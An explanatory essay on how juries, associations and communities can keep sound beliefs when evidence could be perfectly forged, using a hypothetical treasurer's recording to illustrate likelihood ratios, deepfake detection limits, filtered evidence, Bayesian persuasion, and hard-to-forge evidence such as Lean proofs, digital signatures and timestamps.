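# Keeping beliefs sound when a capable manipulator could forge evidence undetectably

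## A manipulator whose fakes cannot be told from real evidence

Epistemic security means protecting a group's ability to form true beliefs and act on them from accidents and attacks. The group may be a jury, a club or a country. Most of what it believes about the world comes from recordings, documents and other people's reports, so anyone who can tamper with those can steer its decisions. Philosophers have worried about large-scale deception for centuries. Generative AI, which produces realistic text, sound, pictures and video on request, has made one version of that worry a practical problem for courts, newsrooms and ordinary associations.

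The hardest form of this problem is a thought experiment in which a manipulator has perfect fakes. A manipulator is someone who shapes what others see or hear so that they believe what suits him, whether or not it is true. Perfect fakes are fabricated evidence that no examination of the item itself can tell from genuine evidence. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, calls such items "deepest fakes" and assumes that they will also cost nothing to make. The question is what a person, a court or a community can still do to hold true beliefs.

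### The treasurer's recording

An association has several hundred members and a treasurer who signs its building contracts. A month before the vote on her re-election, someone anonymously sends every member a two-minute recording of what sounds like the treasurer offering a roofing contractor the job of repairing the association's hall in return for a private payment. The recording has no audible flaws. The treasurer denies that the conversation took place, as she would whether the recording was real or forged.

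If the members believe a fabrication, they remove an honest officer and let whoever made it decide the vote. They could also dismiss a genuine recording because anyone could have faked it, and so keep a corrupt officer. She then benefits from the liar's dividend, the advantage guilty people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) calls these errors credulity and cynicism, and argues that both help people who want to escape accountability.

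To steer between them the members need a measure of what the recording is worth. Evidence for a claim is anything more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(recording appears, if she arranged the bribe) ÷ P(recording appears, if she did not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a recording like this one would surface in 10% of cases where a treasurer had taken a bribe. In the days of tape and hired impersonators, one might have surfaced in 0.1% of cases where the treasurer was innocent, which makes the recording 100 times as likely under guilt as under innocence. If any rival can now make the recording in an afternoon, the second figure might rise to 5%, and the ratio would fall to 2. At a ratio of 1, the members would learn nothing from the recording. The philosopher Don Fallis, whose account Diamantis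 and colleagues adopt, argues that this is how deepfakes do harm. They make a video more likely to appear when the event never happened, so all videos, including real ones, carry less information.

The members cannot detect a perfect fake by inspecting it. That alone does not bring the ratio down to 1, because they can still ask how likely it is that somebody would have made this particular recording and sent it this particular month.

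### Four powers

Public debate about deepfakes mostly concerns forgery, but a manipulator may have other powers. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) lists several, noting that people with something to gain distort, colour, omit, fabricate or leave things strategically vague. Four powers are worth distinguishing, because a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

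Ferrara argues that a forger can now fake the setting in which someone forms a belief (who seems to be present, which claims circulate, who appears to agree) as well as the evidence for it. In a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, an employee joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then transferred large sums on their instructions. The attackers had faked the colleagues using publicly available video and voice recordings.

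A manipulator can also mislead people with real evidence. Suppose the treasurer did say those words, but while playing the villain in a training session on corruption, and the manipulator releases those two minutes of the recording and withholds the other forty. This is filtered evidence, meaning true evidence selected by someone who leaves out what doesn't suit him. The clip is genuine, so it will correctly pass every test of authenticity.

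The association may rely on intermediaries (people or bodies through whom others learn facts they cannot check themselves), such as a hired sound analyst or a journalist. The manipulator can bribe or intimidate these intermediaries, and may even invent them. Ferrara describes fabricated witnesses whose accounts look consistent across years and platforms. Moldoveanu and Baum regard this as the central problem, because the manipulator exploits the commitments that normally make a public statement trustworthy.

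The manipulator's last power is predicting how the committee will behave. He knows that it takes five weeks over any inquiry, so he acts when only four remain. He knows that members distrust anonymous messages and are fond of a retired schoolteacher, so he arranges for her to forward his message. Software helps with this too. Ferrara notes that conversational systems can probe a target's doubts and adapt, and that forgers can test thousands of variants of a message to see which works.

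These powers interact, and a defense against one can make another more dangerous. A flawless detector would end forgery, but it would also make the filtered recording more damaging, because the recording would now be certified as authentic. Ignoring all recordings would also end forgery, but a treasurer who foresaw that rule could take bribes while being recorded, knowing the recording wouldn't be used against her.

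### Descartes's demon and a manipulator with a budget

In 1641, René Descartes imagined a manipulator with unlimited power. In the passage that Diamantis and colleagues quote, a malicious demon devotes all his energy to deceiving him, so that sky, earth, colours and his own hands are illusions. The demon chooses what his victim experiences regardless of the truth, so every experience is equally probable whether a claim about the outside world is true or false. All likelihood ratios then equal 1, and no method of inquiry can extract information about the outside world from experience. Descartes escaped by argument alone. He reasoned that even a deceived man must exist to be deceived, and from there he argued for a benevolent God who would not allow the demon, though few readers have found this second step persuasive.

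Modern philosophers answer the demon differently. Some hold that we should trust perception until we have a specific reason to doubt it, and that we have no specific reason to believe in a demon. Others argue that a real world better explains why stop signs look red to nearly everybody, every day. A third group argues that a world run by a demon would have to differ so much from ours that the bare possibility does not threaten what we know. Diamantis and colleagues show that none of these answers restores trust in the recording. People have ample evidence that fakes exist, forgery is a simple explanation of a damaging clip, and a false clip could easily have reached the members. They conclude that doubt about digital media is in some respects harder to dispel than Descartes's doubt.

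That is right about a recording considered alone, but it is much less convincing once we also consider the person who would have had to fake it, because his powers are limited. He wants to be rid of the treasurer, so evidence in her favour is unlikely to be his work. Even if he can forge files easily, a fake conversation on 3 March has to fit where she and the contractor were that day, and he may not know that she spent it in hospital. He has rivals, among them the contractor's competitors and the treasurer's friends, who would gain by exposing him. Most of the world is also outside his control, including the bank's ledgers and the state of the roof. Each of these provides observations whose probability depends on whether the bribe happened, which a defence against the demon would not have.

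Diamantis and colleagues raise a further worry. The demon keeps his illusions consistent, but a world full of perfect fakes will contain recordings that contradict each other, with nothing in the recordings themselves to show which to believe. The members may find that bewildering, but they should also notice that when two recordings contradict each other, at least one must be false, which is a clue the demon would never give them.

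In *Exploring epistemic security* (2022), Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes that epistemic security keeps knowledge safe as national security keeps a country safe. It includes the capacity to produce true information, to tell fact from fiction, to spot unsupported claims and untrustworthy sources, and to communicate well enough to act together. So even when good information is circulating, people must respond to it differently from how they respond to rubbish. Seger wants to make it harder to spread disinformation and easier to find sound guidance, but nobody could make deception harder for the demon.

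Her account also explains why the definition mentions accident. In 2017, two men shouting on an Underground platform and false reports of gunfire on Twitter set off a stampede at Oxford Circus in London that nobody had planned. *Below the Surface* (2026), which applies the idea to science, likewise covers a society's internal weaknesses as well as outside threats.

### How well people and software detect fakes

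Testing a recording cannot reveal whether it is fake if the forger's output has exactly the same statistical distribution as genuine items. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) contains a proof that, in this case, no detector can be more accurate than one that ignores the item and always picks the more common class. If there are nine genuine recordings for every fake, that strategy is right 90% of the time but catches no fakes.

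When fakes still differ statistically from real evidence, the best possible detector assigns each item to whichever process was more likely to have produced it. It makes errors because the two processes can produce some of the same items. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) gives the minimum error rate, for equal numbers of real and fake items, as (1 − TV) ÷ 2. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.2, even an ideal detector errs 40% of the time. The formula does not give the distance for any actual generator, and the differences between how a camera and a neural network work do not guarantee that it stays above zero.

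Software can still tell many present-day fakes from real evidence, at least on familiar material. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 people correctly judged 63.3% of clips from an established deepfake collection at first viewing, while detectors in earlier research had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same clips. For voices, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports judgments from 1,768 listeners on 138 speech-generating systems. Listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. An in-house detector averaged 94.5%.

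Fakes from recent generators are harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent video models to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public. Viewers caught 52.6% of them. Nine published detectors scored between 44.0 and 69.7 on a scale (AUROC) where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation; the same nine had scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on an older collection. Detectors also miss most modern fake photographs. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), no image detector caught more than 13.5% of them when set to flag 5% of genuine pictures. A flag from the best detector therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.7 in favour of fakery, and a clean result has a ratio of about 1.1 in favour of genuineness, which is almost no evidence.

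The treasurer's case depends on a voice, and reports conflict on how well software detects fake ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) puts nine of eleven downloadable audio detectors between 47.6% and 62.9% on current fakes, far below Müller and Choong's 94.5%. The source is a vendor promoting its own detector, so its figures call for some caution, but it gives a plausible explanation, which is that most free detectors were trained on speech systems built in 2018 or earlier. Müller and Choong also warn that detectors perform poorly on systems they were not trained on. The members cannot reliably settle the question by listening, either. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a study with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners took clone and original for the same person about 80% of the time and recognised a recording as AI-made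 only about 60% of the time.

Ordinary sharing makes fake videos harder to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to a video when it is shared on social media, and the share of fakes that a group of specially trained AI models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

Retraining can fix some of these failures. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on the output of one new generator, it scored above 93 on three commercial generators it had never seen. But it stayed at about 70 on a fourth, and retraining on a different generator lowered its average score. Whether a fake is undetectable also depends on who or what is checking it. Viewers flagged 25.2% of the clips from one model and 24.0% of genuine footage, so they could not tell the two apart, but the fake clips were comparatively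 easy for three of the detectors to identify.

The main reason to plan for undetectable fakes is that the manipulator chooses which generator to use. A detector's average score over many generators shows how well it would do against one picked at random, and he does not pick at random. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) rightly advises users to judge a detector by its result in the weakest setting that matters to them. Forgers also learn from detectors. Diamantis and colleagues recall that soon after researchers found that deepfaked faces blinked oddly, forgers corrected the blinking. Anyone who can run a detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Finally, a procedure that copes with perfect fakes will also cope with clumsy ones, but not necessarily the reverse.

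Planning for the worst can lead people to stop believing anything. Müller and Choong report that listeners accepted 64.1% of genuine recordings in 2026, down from 72.7% in a comparable study in 2021. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested photographs of the kind that people submit in civil disputes. Lay participants rejected 35.8% of the authentic pictures, and 51.3% of the authentic receipts and lists. An innocent treasurer who answers the recording with genuine paperwork may be disbelieved in the same way.

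### Two claims to test

The first claim is that detection cannot be the foundation of a group's defences, because if every other safeguard depends on a detector's verdict of "real" or "fake", they all fail when the detector is wrong. The evidence from 2026 supports this claim for detection based on an item's content. Detectors can still provide weak evidence to use alongside other evidence. The 2026 findings do not apply to provenance, the record of where an item came from and who handled it.

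The second, more ambitious claim is that sound rules of discussion and good collective habits of inquiry can be the foundation instead. This goes against Descartes, who thought a person's own reasoning was the surest way to reach the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes the opposing view, now dominant in the study of how people learn from one another, that the right social organisation and norms improve the chances of reaching the truth. Elmas (2026) offers a little evidence for this view in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, a study of a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether pictures and videos are real. The forum's collective verdict was right on 72.3% of 285 test posts. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons tried to trace an item to its source, but summaries of the whole discussion mentioned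 such tracing about four times as often. However, the forum grew more inclined over the year to call real items fake, so shared habits can also spread errors.

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that photography survived long-standing trickery because photographers developed norms against manipulation and punished those who broke them, and he expects the same of video. Diamantis and colleagues, who put their own trust in the adversarial trial, object that nobody can enforce a ban on fakes that nobody can identify. The association could expel any member who circulates a forgery, but it would never catch the man who made this one. If the association is to rely on habits, they must be ones that members can keep, and enforce on each other, without knowing whether the recording is genuine.

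## Working out what evidence is worth when it could be forged

The chance that somebody would have forged the treasurer's recording limits how high its likelihood ratio can be, however good the recording sounds. The members can calculate both the ratio and this limit.

The calculation uses three probabilities. Let a be the chance that genuine evidence turns up if the claim is true. Let f be the chance, if the claim is false, of a false alarm without forgery, such as a joke taken literally or another woman with a similar voice. Let m be the chance that someone wants the claim believed and would forge the evidence if none existed.

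If the treasurer did ask for a bribe, the members receive a genuine recording with probability a, and in the remaining 1 − a of cases a forger supplies one with probability m. If she did not, they receive an honest false alarm with probability f, and otherwise a forgery with probability m. So:

likelihood ratio = (a + (1 − a)m) ÷ (f + (1 − f)m)

Suppose builders in the town routinely record their calls, so a real offer would produce a recording 80% of the time, and honest false alarms happen 1% of the time. The members start out thinking there is a 20% chance she is corrupt, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds they should hold after hearing the recording.

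| Chance of forgery (m) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that she is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 13.6 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The ratio can never exceed 1/m, because its numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and its denominator is m + f(1 − m), which is at least m. If there is a 5% chance that someone would have forged the recording, its ratio is at most 20, even if genuine recordings always surface and honest mistakes never happen.

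This changes where the members should spend their effort. If nobody could forge recordings, cutting honest false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise the ratio from 80 to 800. With m at 5%, the same improvement raises it only from 13.6 to 15.9, whereas halving m raises it to 23.2. The formula assumes that a forger is equally likely to act whether the accused is guilty or innocent. If that is wrong, the ceiling on the ratio depends only on how likely the forger is to act when the accused is innocent.

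### Which fakes weaken a recording

Don Fallis uses the same ratio, which he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals, to argue that deepfakes make every video less informative. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he compares videos to the stripes of venomous coral snakes. Some harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and where king snakes are common, a predator learns less from seeing stripes, even though the coral snakes have not changed. Harris points out in *Real Fakes* (2022) that a snake specialist who can tell the species apart loses no information. Nobody can tell a perfect fake from a real video, so everyone learns less from video, as the predator does from stripes.

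The likelihood ratio is different from the belief it produces, though the two are easily confused. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) illustrates Fallis's argument with a video of a politician committing a crime, which has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and perhaps 0.5 afterwards. A viewer who put the probability of the crime at 0.5 both before and after watching has learned nothing from the video. But if the viewer started at 0.1, reaching 0.5 implies a likelihood ratio of 9, so the video was still good evidence.

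Harris argues that the value of a video as evidence depends on the propensity of convincing and relevant fakes to appear, rather than on the number of fakes in circulation, which is the count the snake comparison suggests. That propensity depends on people's abilities and motives, on the money and effort forgery takes, and on whether anyone removes fakes before they spread. He imagines that a real video of a politician using a slur comes out just before an election, and that the politician's opponents had been about to fake one but dropped the plan when the real one appeared. No relevant fake exists, yet viewers would have seen much the same video if the politician had been innocent. Counting everyone who is able to fake a video doesn't work either, since a society of saints could own the same software as everyone else and still trust its recordings.

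That propensity is close to what m measures, and it varies between recordings. Harris observes that people have far more reason to fake a politician saying a slur than saying a platitude. Similarly, a recording of the treasurer reading last month's minutes deserves nearly full trust, even though the same software could fake it.

### Estimating the chance of forgery

When inspection can't reveal a forgery, how much a recording should count depends on who had the motive and opportunity to forge it, and on the expense and risk of doing so. The members can begin by listing the people who would gain from the treasurer's removal and estimating what each would have to spend and how likely they would be to get caught. Small chances add up across the list. If 20 people each have an independent 1% chance of forging a recording, the chance that at least one would do so is 18%. The ratio is then 4.4,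 and the members should end up at about 52%. Cheap software raises m both by making each person more willing to forge a recording and by adding to the list people who could never have hired an impersonator.

They can also learn something from timing. Suppose that m is 5% over the year, that a forger would choose the month before the vote 80% of the time, and that genuine recordings surface evenly through the year. The ratio for a recording that arrives that month then falls from 13.6 to about 2.5. But honest whistle-blowers also like to speak up before a vote. If they too choose that month 80% of the time, the ratio returns to about 13.7. Convenient timing counts against a recording only to the extent that forgers are more likely than honest sources to choose that time.

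Diamantis and colleagues expect fakes to be more concentrated in litigation than elsewhere, because the parties have so much to gain. An estimate of m taken from the internet as a whole would therefore be too low for a courtroom, and probably for a contested election in a small association.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga doubt that fakes will ruin recordings as evidence. Animals go on relying on signals that other animals mimic, because faking takes a lot of resources, because cheats suffer for it, or because both sides gain from honesty, and they argue that photography has similar protections. The argument about resources is much weaker now than in 2022, when they could say that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and plenty of good footage. They also concede that a signal may lose its value as evidence once honest and dishonest versions are equally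 easy to make, which is roughly the case for someone who can make perfect fakes.

They have a better argument, which is that nobody would bother to forge recordings if everyone ignored them. The association's figures show how this might limit forgery. Suppose the members remove a treasurer whenever they think she is more likely than not to be corrupt. Starting from 20%, they need a ratio of at least 4, and the recording provides that only while m is below about 20%. Above that level, a recording no longer changes the vote, so there is no point in forging one. Forgery should therefore rise to about that level and then stop rising. Recordings would keep some value, but at that point about half of the treasurers whom the members remove because of a recording would be innocent.

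Atencia-Linares and Artiga add that trusting recordings can still be worthwhile when most of them are fake, provided that false beliefs do little harm. Their example is a large number of fake videos of cats doing funny things. Their reasoning holds in that case, but it doesn't extend to a vote on whether to remove a treasurer, where a false belief could do much more harm.

When recordings can be forged, testimony can become less reliable too. Diamantis and colleagues recount the philosopher Regina Rini's argument that recordings serve as a backstop for testimony, because people are more careful to tell the truth when a recording might contradict them. The treasurer's denial used to carry some weight for that reason. If she can expect the members to doubt any recording that contradicts her, she risks less by lying, so they should give her denial less weight too.

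### True evidence chosen by an interested party

Reducing m to zero would not protect the members from someone who selects among genuine items. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a coin that is biased to land heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky concludes that the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

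If the speaker had decided to report those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and the chance that it favours heads is 89%. If his practice is to report every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the ratio is 1/16 and the chance is 6%. If he wanted the listener to believe in heads and picked three heads at random from however many there were, the listener learns only that there were at least three. That would happen 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70% of the time with one that favours tails, so the ratio is 1.4 and the chance is 59%. The report is identical and true in all three cases, so the listener has to consider how likely this speaker was to make it, given how he chooses what to report.

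The association would learn most by finding out how much material the sender searched. Suppose a random hour of a corrupt treasurer's calls has a 2% chance of containing something incriminating, and an honest treasurer's has a 0.1% chance, since honest people also joke and quote others. An incriminating passage from a randomly chosen hour is then 20 times as likely if the treasurer is corrupt as if she is honest. But if the sender went through 1,000 hours and kept the worst two minutes, he would almost certainly find something if she were corrupt, and would find something 63% of the time if she were honest. Finding an incriminating passage would then be only about 1.6 times as likely if she were corrupt.

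What a speaker leaves out can be informative too. Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to persuade a listener that a box contains a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but need not say everything. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says the listener's belief should start at 50%, climb with each favourable sign the arguer mentions, and drop sharply when the arguer concludes, because the listener then knows there are no more signs to come. Another commenter adds that if lightning kills the arguer just after he begins, the listener should stay at almost exactly 50%, since the arguer did not choose to stop and his silence doesn't show how little he had left to say.

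This reasoning requires knowing whose side the arguer is on. A third commenter points out that someone paid by the other side could argue badly on purpose. A friend of the treasurer, for example, might spread a weak accusation against her, hoping the members will conclude that nobody has a better one.

Yudkowsky warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss any unwelcome argument on the grounds that somebody selected it. A member who has followed the dispute for months already knows most of what each side would say, so a new argument gives him little reason to suspect that important facts are missing, and he has to address the argument itself. Someone hearing the case for the first time, and from only one side, has much more reason to be wary.

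### What silence is worth

The economist Paul Milgrom worked out how much listeners can infer from silence when nobody can forge the evidence. Suppose the treasurer has a bank statement, the members know she has it, and showing it takes no money or effort. Her unexplained income is equally likely to be £0, £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 or £50,000. If the members responded to silence by assuming the average, £25,000, a treasurer with £20,000 or less would do better to show the statement. Silence would then imply £30,000 or more, an average of £40,000, so a treasurer with £30,000 would show hers too. That would leave an average of £45,000, so a treasurer with £40,000 would do the same. Only a treasurer with £50,000 has no reason to show her statement, so the members can assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

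This conclusion weakens if she might have lost the statement. Suppose that 90% of innocent treasurers can produce a clean statement and that no guilty one can. A guilty treasurer is then ten times as likely as an innocent one to stay silent, so silence is strong evidence of guilt but not proof.

Forgery makes silence much weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose 80% of guilty treasurers would forge a clean statement, while innocent ones who had lost theirs would not. Then 20% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent stay silent, so silence is only twice as likely from a guilty treasurer as from an innocent one, down from ten times. If 90% of the guilty would forge, silence is equally likely from both and is no evidence either way. If all of them would, only innocent treasurers would fail to produce a statement. A clean statement is weak evidence too, since at an 80% forgery rate it is only 1.1 times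 as likely from an innocent treasurer as from a guilty one.

However, it matters who would do the forging. If no recording of a bribe had surfaced, that absence would have had a ratio of about 0.2, which is good evidence of innocence, regardless of m. An enemy who would forge a recording whether or not she was guilty makes such an absence rarer without changing its value as evidence. The absence does lose its value when the people with the most to hide are also the most willing to forge.

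Adding interested parties doesn't always produce more information. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that when hiding or falsifying information is burdensome, parties will, under some conditions, reveal more if others reveal more. When disclosing information is burdensome, they reveal less if others reveal more, because each can rely on the others to disclose, and an extra party can leave the listener worse off. An association that wants people to come forward should therefore make it easy to do so before inviting more of them.

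### A prosecutor who neither lies nor hides anything

A manipulator who can choose which investigation takes place can mislead a perfectly rational audience without forging or withholding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants only to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full results.

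The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that gives a damning result for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get that result. A defendant with a damning result is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

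The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she reasons correctly. To be rational, her beliefs only have to average out to the 30% she started with, and they do, because she puts the chance of guilt at 50% for 60 defendants and at 0% for the other 40. The prosecutor gains by making her just sure enough to convict, since making her 99% sure would only get him the same conviction. The investigation doesn't help her, because she decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking.

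A stricter standard of proof limits what the prosecutor can do. If the judge convicts only when she is 90% sure of guilt, he can win at most about 33 convictions, 3 of them of innocent people. But he has to know her standard. Robertson finds that he still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion. If he designs his investigation for a judge who needs 50% and then meets one who needs 90%, he gets no convictions. A group might therefore do well to hide from a would-be manipulator how much proof it will demand, and better still to choose the tests itself. If the treasurer's rival briefs the sound analyst, he will ask whether the voice resembles hers, which it would even if the call were forged, and not whether the call appears in the phone company's records.

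Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops that assumption. With some probability, the sender can replace the official report with any message he likes, and the receiver cannot tell whether he has done so. Suppose the prosecutor replaces every report he can with a damning one. If his chance of being able to replace a report is below three in seven, he loses nothing. He can order a more accurate investigation, rely on the forged reports to mislead the judge, and still get his 60 convictions. If the chance is above three in seven, so many damning reports are forged that the judge will think a defendant with one is more likely innocent than guilty, however accurate the investigation, and she will acquit everyone.

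### Lies that no single item refutes

Evidence that could not exist if a claim were true refutes that claim outright. Many lies cannot be refuted this way, but the liar may still be unable to produce the pattern of evidence that the truth would have produced. Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, work out when this exposes a liar. Their field is mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people's choices lead to the right outcome. In their model, people can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

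Banerjee and Chen give the example of a lawsuit over damages that may be low, medium or high. A certain document rules out low damages. Plaintiffs with medium damages have it 60% of the time, and plaintiffs with high damages 40% of the time. A plaintiff with medium damages wants the court to think they are high, and none of her evidence contradicts that. If she withholds the document a third of the times she has it, she presents it 40% of the time, as an honest plaintiff with high damages would. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception, and no rule the court adopts can reliably detect it. A plaintiff with high damages cannot imitate one with medium damages this way, because she has the document only 40% of the time and would need to present it 60% of the time.

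The court can defeat her if the example changes slightly, so that high damages occasionally produce a second document that medium damages never do. Her evidence still doesn't refute her claim, but she can no longer match the pattern because she can never produce that second document. The court can therefore let her opponent, who knows the truth, bet against the pattern she claims.

Banerjee and Chen explain the bet with a pack of cards. Someone who knows that a black card is missing offers a bet in which he wins 99 cents if the next card is red and loses a dollar if it is black. He would lose half a cent on average with a full pack, but with one black card missing he gains about a cent and a half. His willingness to bet is evidence about the pack, even though no single card drawn could prove that a black one was missing.

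Banerjee and Chen prove that a court can reach the right outcome, whatever the parties want, if and only if no perfect deception can make one kind of case pass unrefuted for another that calls for a different outcome. The result relies on the strong assumptions that the parties know the truth and that the court knows how often each kind of evidence turns up in each kind of case. Banerjee and Chen do not offer their scheme of bets and payments as a practical procedure. The paper is useful to the association because it shows that a claim can be false even though every item of evidence fits it.

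A manipulator who can make perfect fakes escapes the model's main restriction, because he can add evidence as well as withhold it. But he still has to know what pattern to copy. Suppose he accuses the treasurer of taking bribes on ten contracts and supplies a recording for each. If real bribes produce recordings 80% of the time, ten real bribes would all be recorded only about one time in nine. A better-informed forger would leave out a couple of recordings, much as the plaintiff sometimes withholds her document.

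He also has to be able to fake every kind of evidence the truth would leave behind. Suppose a real bribe would show up in the contractor's bank records 70% of the time, an innocent payment would look like a bribe 5% of the time, and the manipulator cannot alter the records. The members check the records and find nothing, which has a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. They can multiply this by the recording's ratio as long as the two pieces of evidence do not share a source. If m is 0.5, the recording's 1.8 becomes about 0.56, and their belief that the treasurer is corrupt falls from 20% to 12%. To match the whole pattern, the manipulator would have needed to know that the members would check the bank's records and to alter them first.

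## Choosing evidence that stays hard to forge

The bank's ledgers helped the members because altering them takes access to the bank's systems, which skill at faking recordings doesn't provide. Other kinds of evidence are hard to forge for similar reasons. To produce them, a forger must hold a secret key, have acted before a certain date, get a particular person's help or give a valid argument, and the members can check for these without judging whether an item looks real. Even a manipulator who can make perfect fakes must then steal, bribe or plan far ahead. Fewer people can do that, and they are more likely to be caught, so m, the chance of forgery, is lower.

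### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them, so people can accept them from an author they don't trust. Lean is a programming language for writing a statement and its proof so precisely that a small program can check whether every step follows. The program rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it is.

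In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At first nobody outside the company had seen the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI then posted a computer-checkable version in Lean, which took a further 17 hours to write and check using its model GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can now verify the mathematics without taking the company's word for it. Lean can also settle disputes between experts. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) noted that in August three researchers answered a claimed quantum algorithm with a computer-checked proof that the resources it needs grow exponentially.

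The weak point of a proof checked in Lean is the statement being proved, because someone still has to read the Lean version and decide whether it means what the author claims in English. OpenAI proved that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. According to The Next Web, the result was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

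An author can also add assumptions, called axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and anything can be proved from a false one. The page *p_ne_np* in Reservoir, a public index of Lean software, advertises a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check), but the proof relies on two added axioms. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims the opposite. The two claims cannot both be right, and the question remains open. Reservoir's *P vs NP* page describes a separate project whose developers used Lean to refute several assumptions behind their earlier attempt.

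Even so, readers have far less to check than they would without Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a release that lists twelve formal statements and the axioms each depends on. To learn what the proofs establish, a reader can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### Signatures and the keys behind them

Lean cannot establish what the treasurer said on 3 March, because evidence about an event has to come from some person or device. A digital signature lets the members check which one.

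The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key she keeps secret and a public key she gives to everyone. Her software reduces the file to a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. It then combines the hash with her private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. To know whose key it is, they usually rely on a certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named person or product.

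A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular private key on exactly that file. Condrey (2026) stresses in *Witnessd* that little else follows. If Alice signs a document, she shows that she holds the key and stands behind the text, but a language model may have written every word. To get her signature, a forger has to steal her key, trick or bribe her into signing, or persuade the certificate authority to put her name on his own key.

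Signatures work best for statements that people want attributed to them, such as contracts and payment instructions. Their signatures don't help with statements they would rather deny. A treasurer asking for a bribe will not sign the request, so the lack of her signature doesn't make a recording of it more likely to be fake. A signature from the device that recorded her would help.

Some cameras now sign what they capture. Apple (2026) introduced a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the image sensor signs the raw data before the operating system receives it, so someone who controls the software cannot substitute other pixels. Apple's servers later turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that too. A forger can still photograph a fake displayed on a screen, and the signature would be valid because the sensor did capture that light. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*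 (2026) reports that developers raised this objection. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the camera faced a three-dimensional subject or a flat display. As of December 2026, this check covers only still images. A voice recorder that signed its files would need a similar check, since a forger could play a fake to it through a loudspeaker.

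### Timestamps and commitments

A hash also lets someone keep a file secret and later prove that it existed by a certain date. She publishes the hash, sends it to a service that signs it together with the time, or has it entered in Bitcoin's public ledger. When she later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. This is called a commitment because she can no longer change the file without the mismatch showing.

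A forger who wants a document timestamped last March must have made it by then, before he knew what the dispute would be about. Otherwise he has to corrupt the timestamp service or get the people who maintain the ledger to collude.

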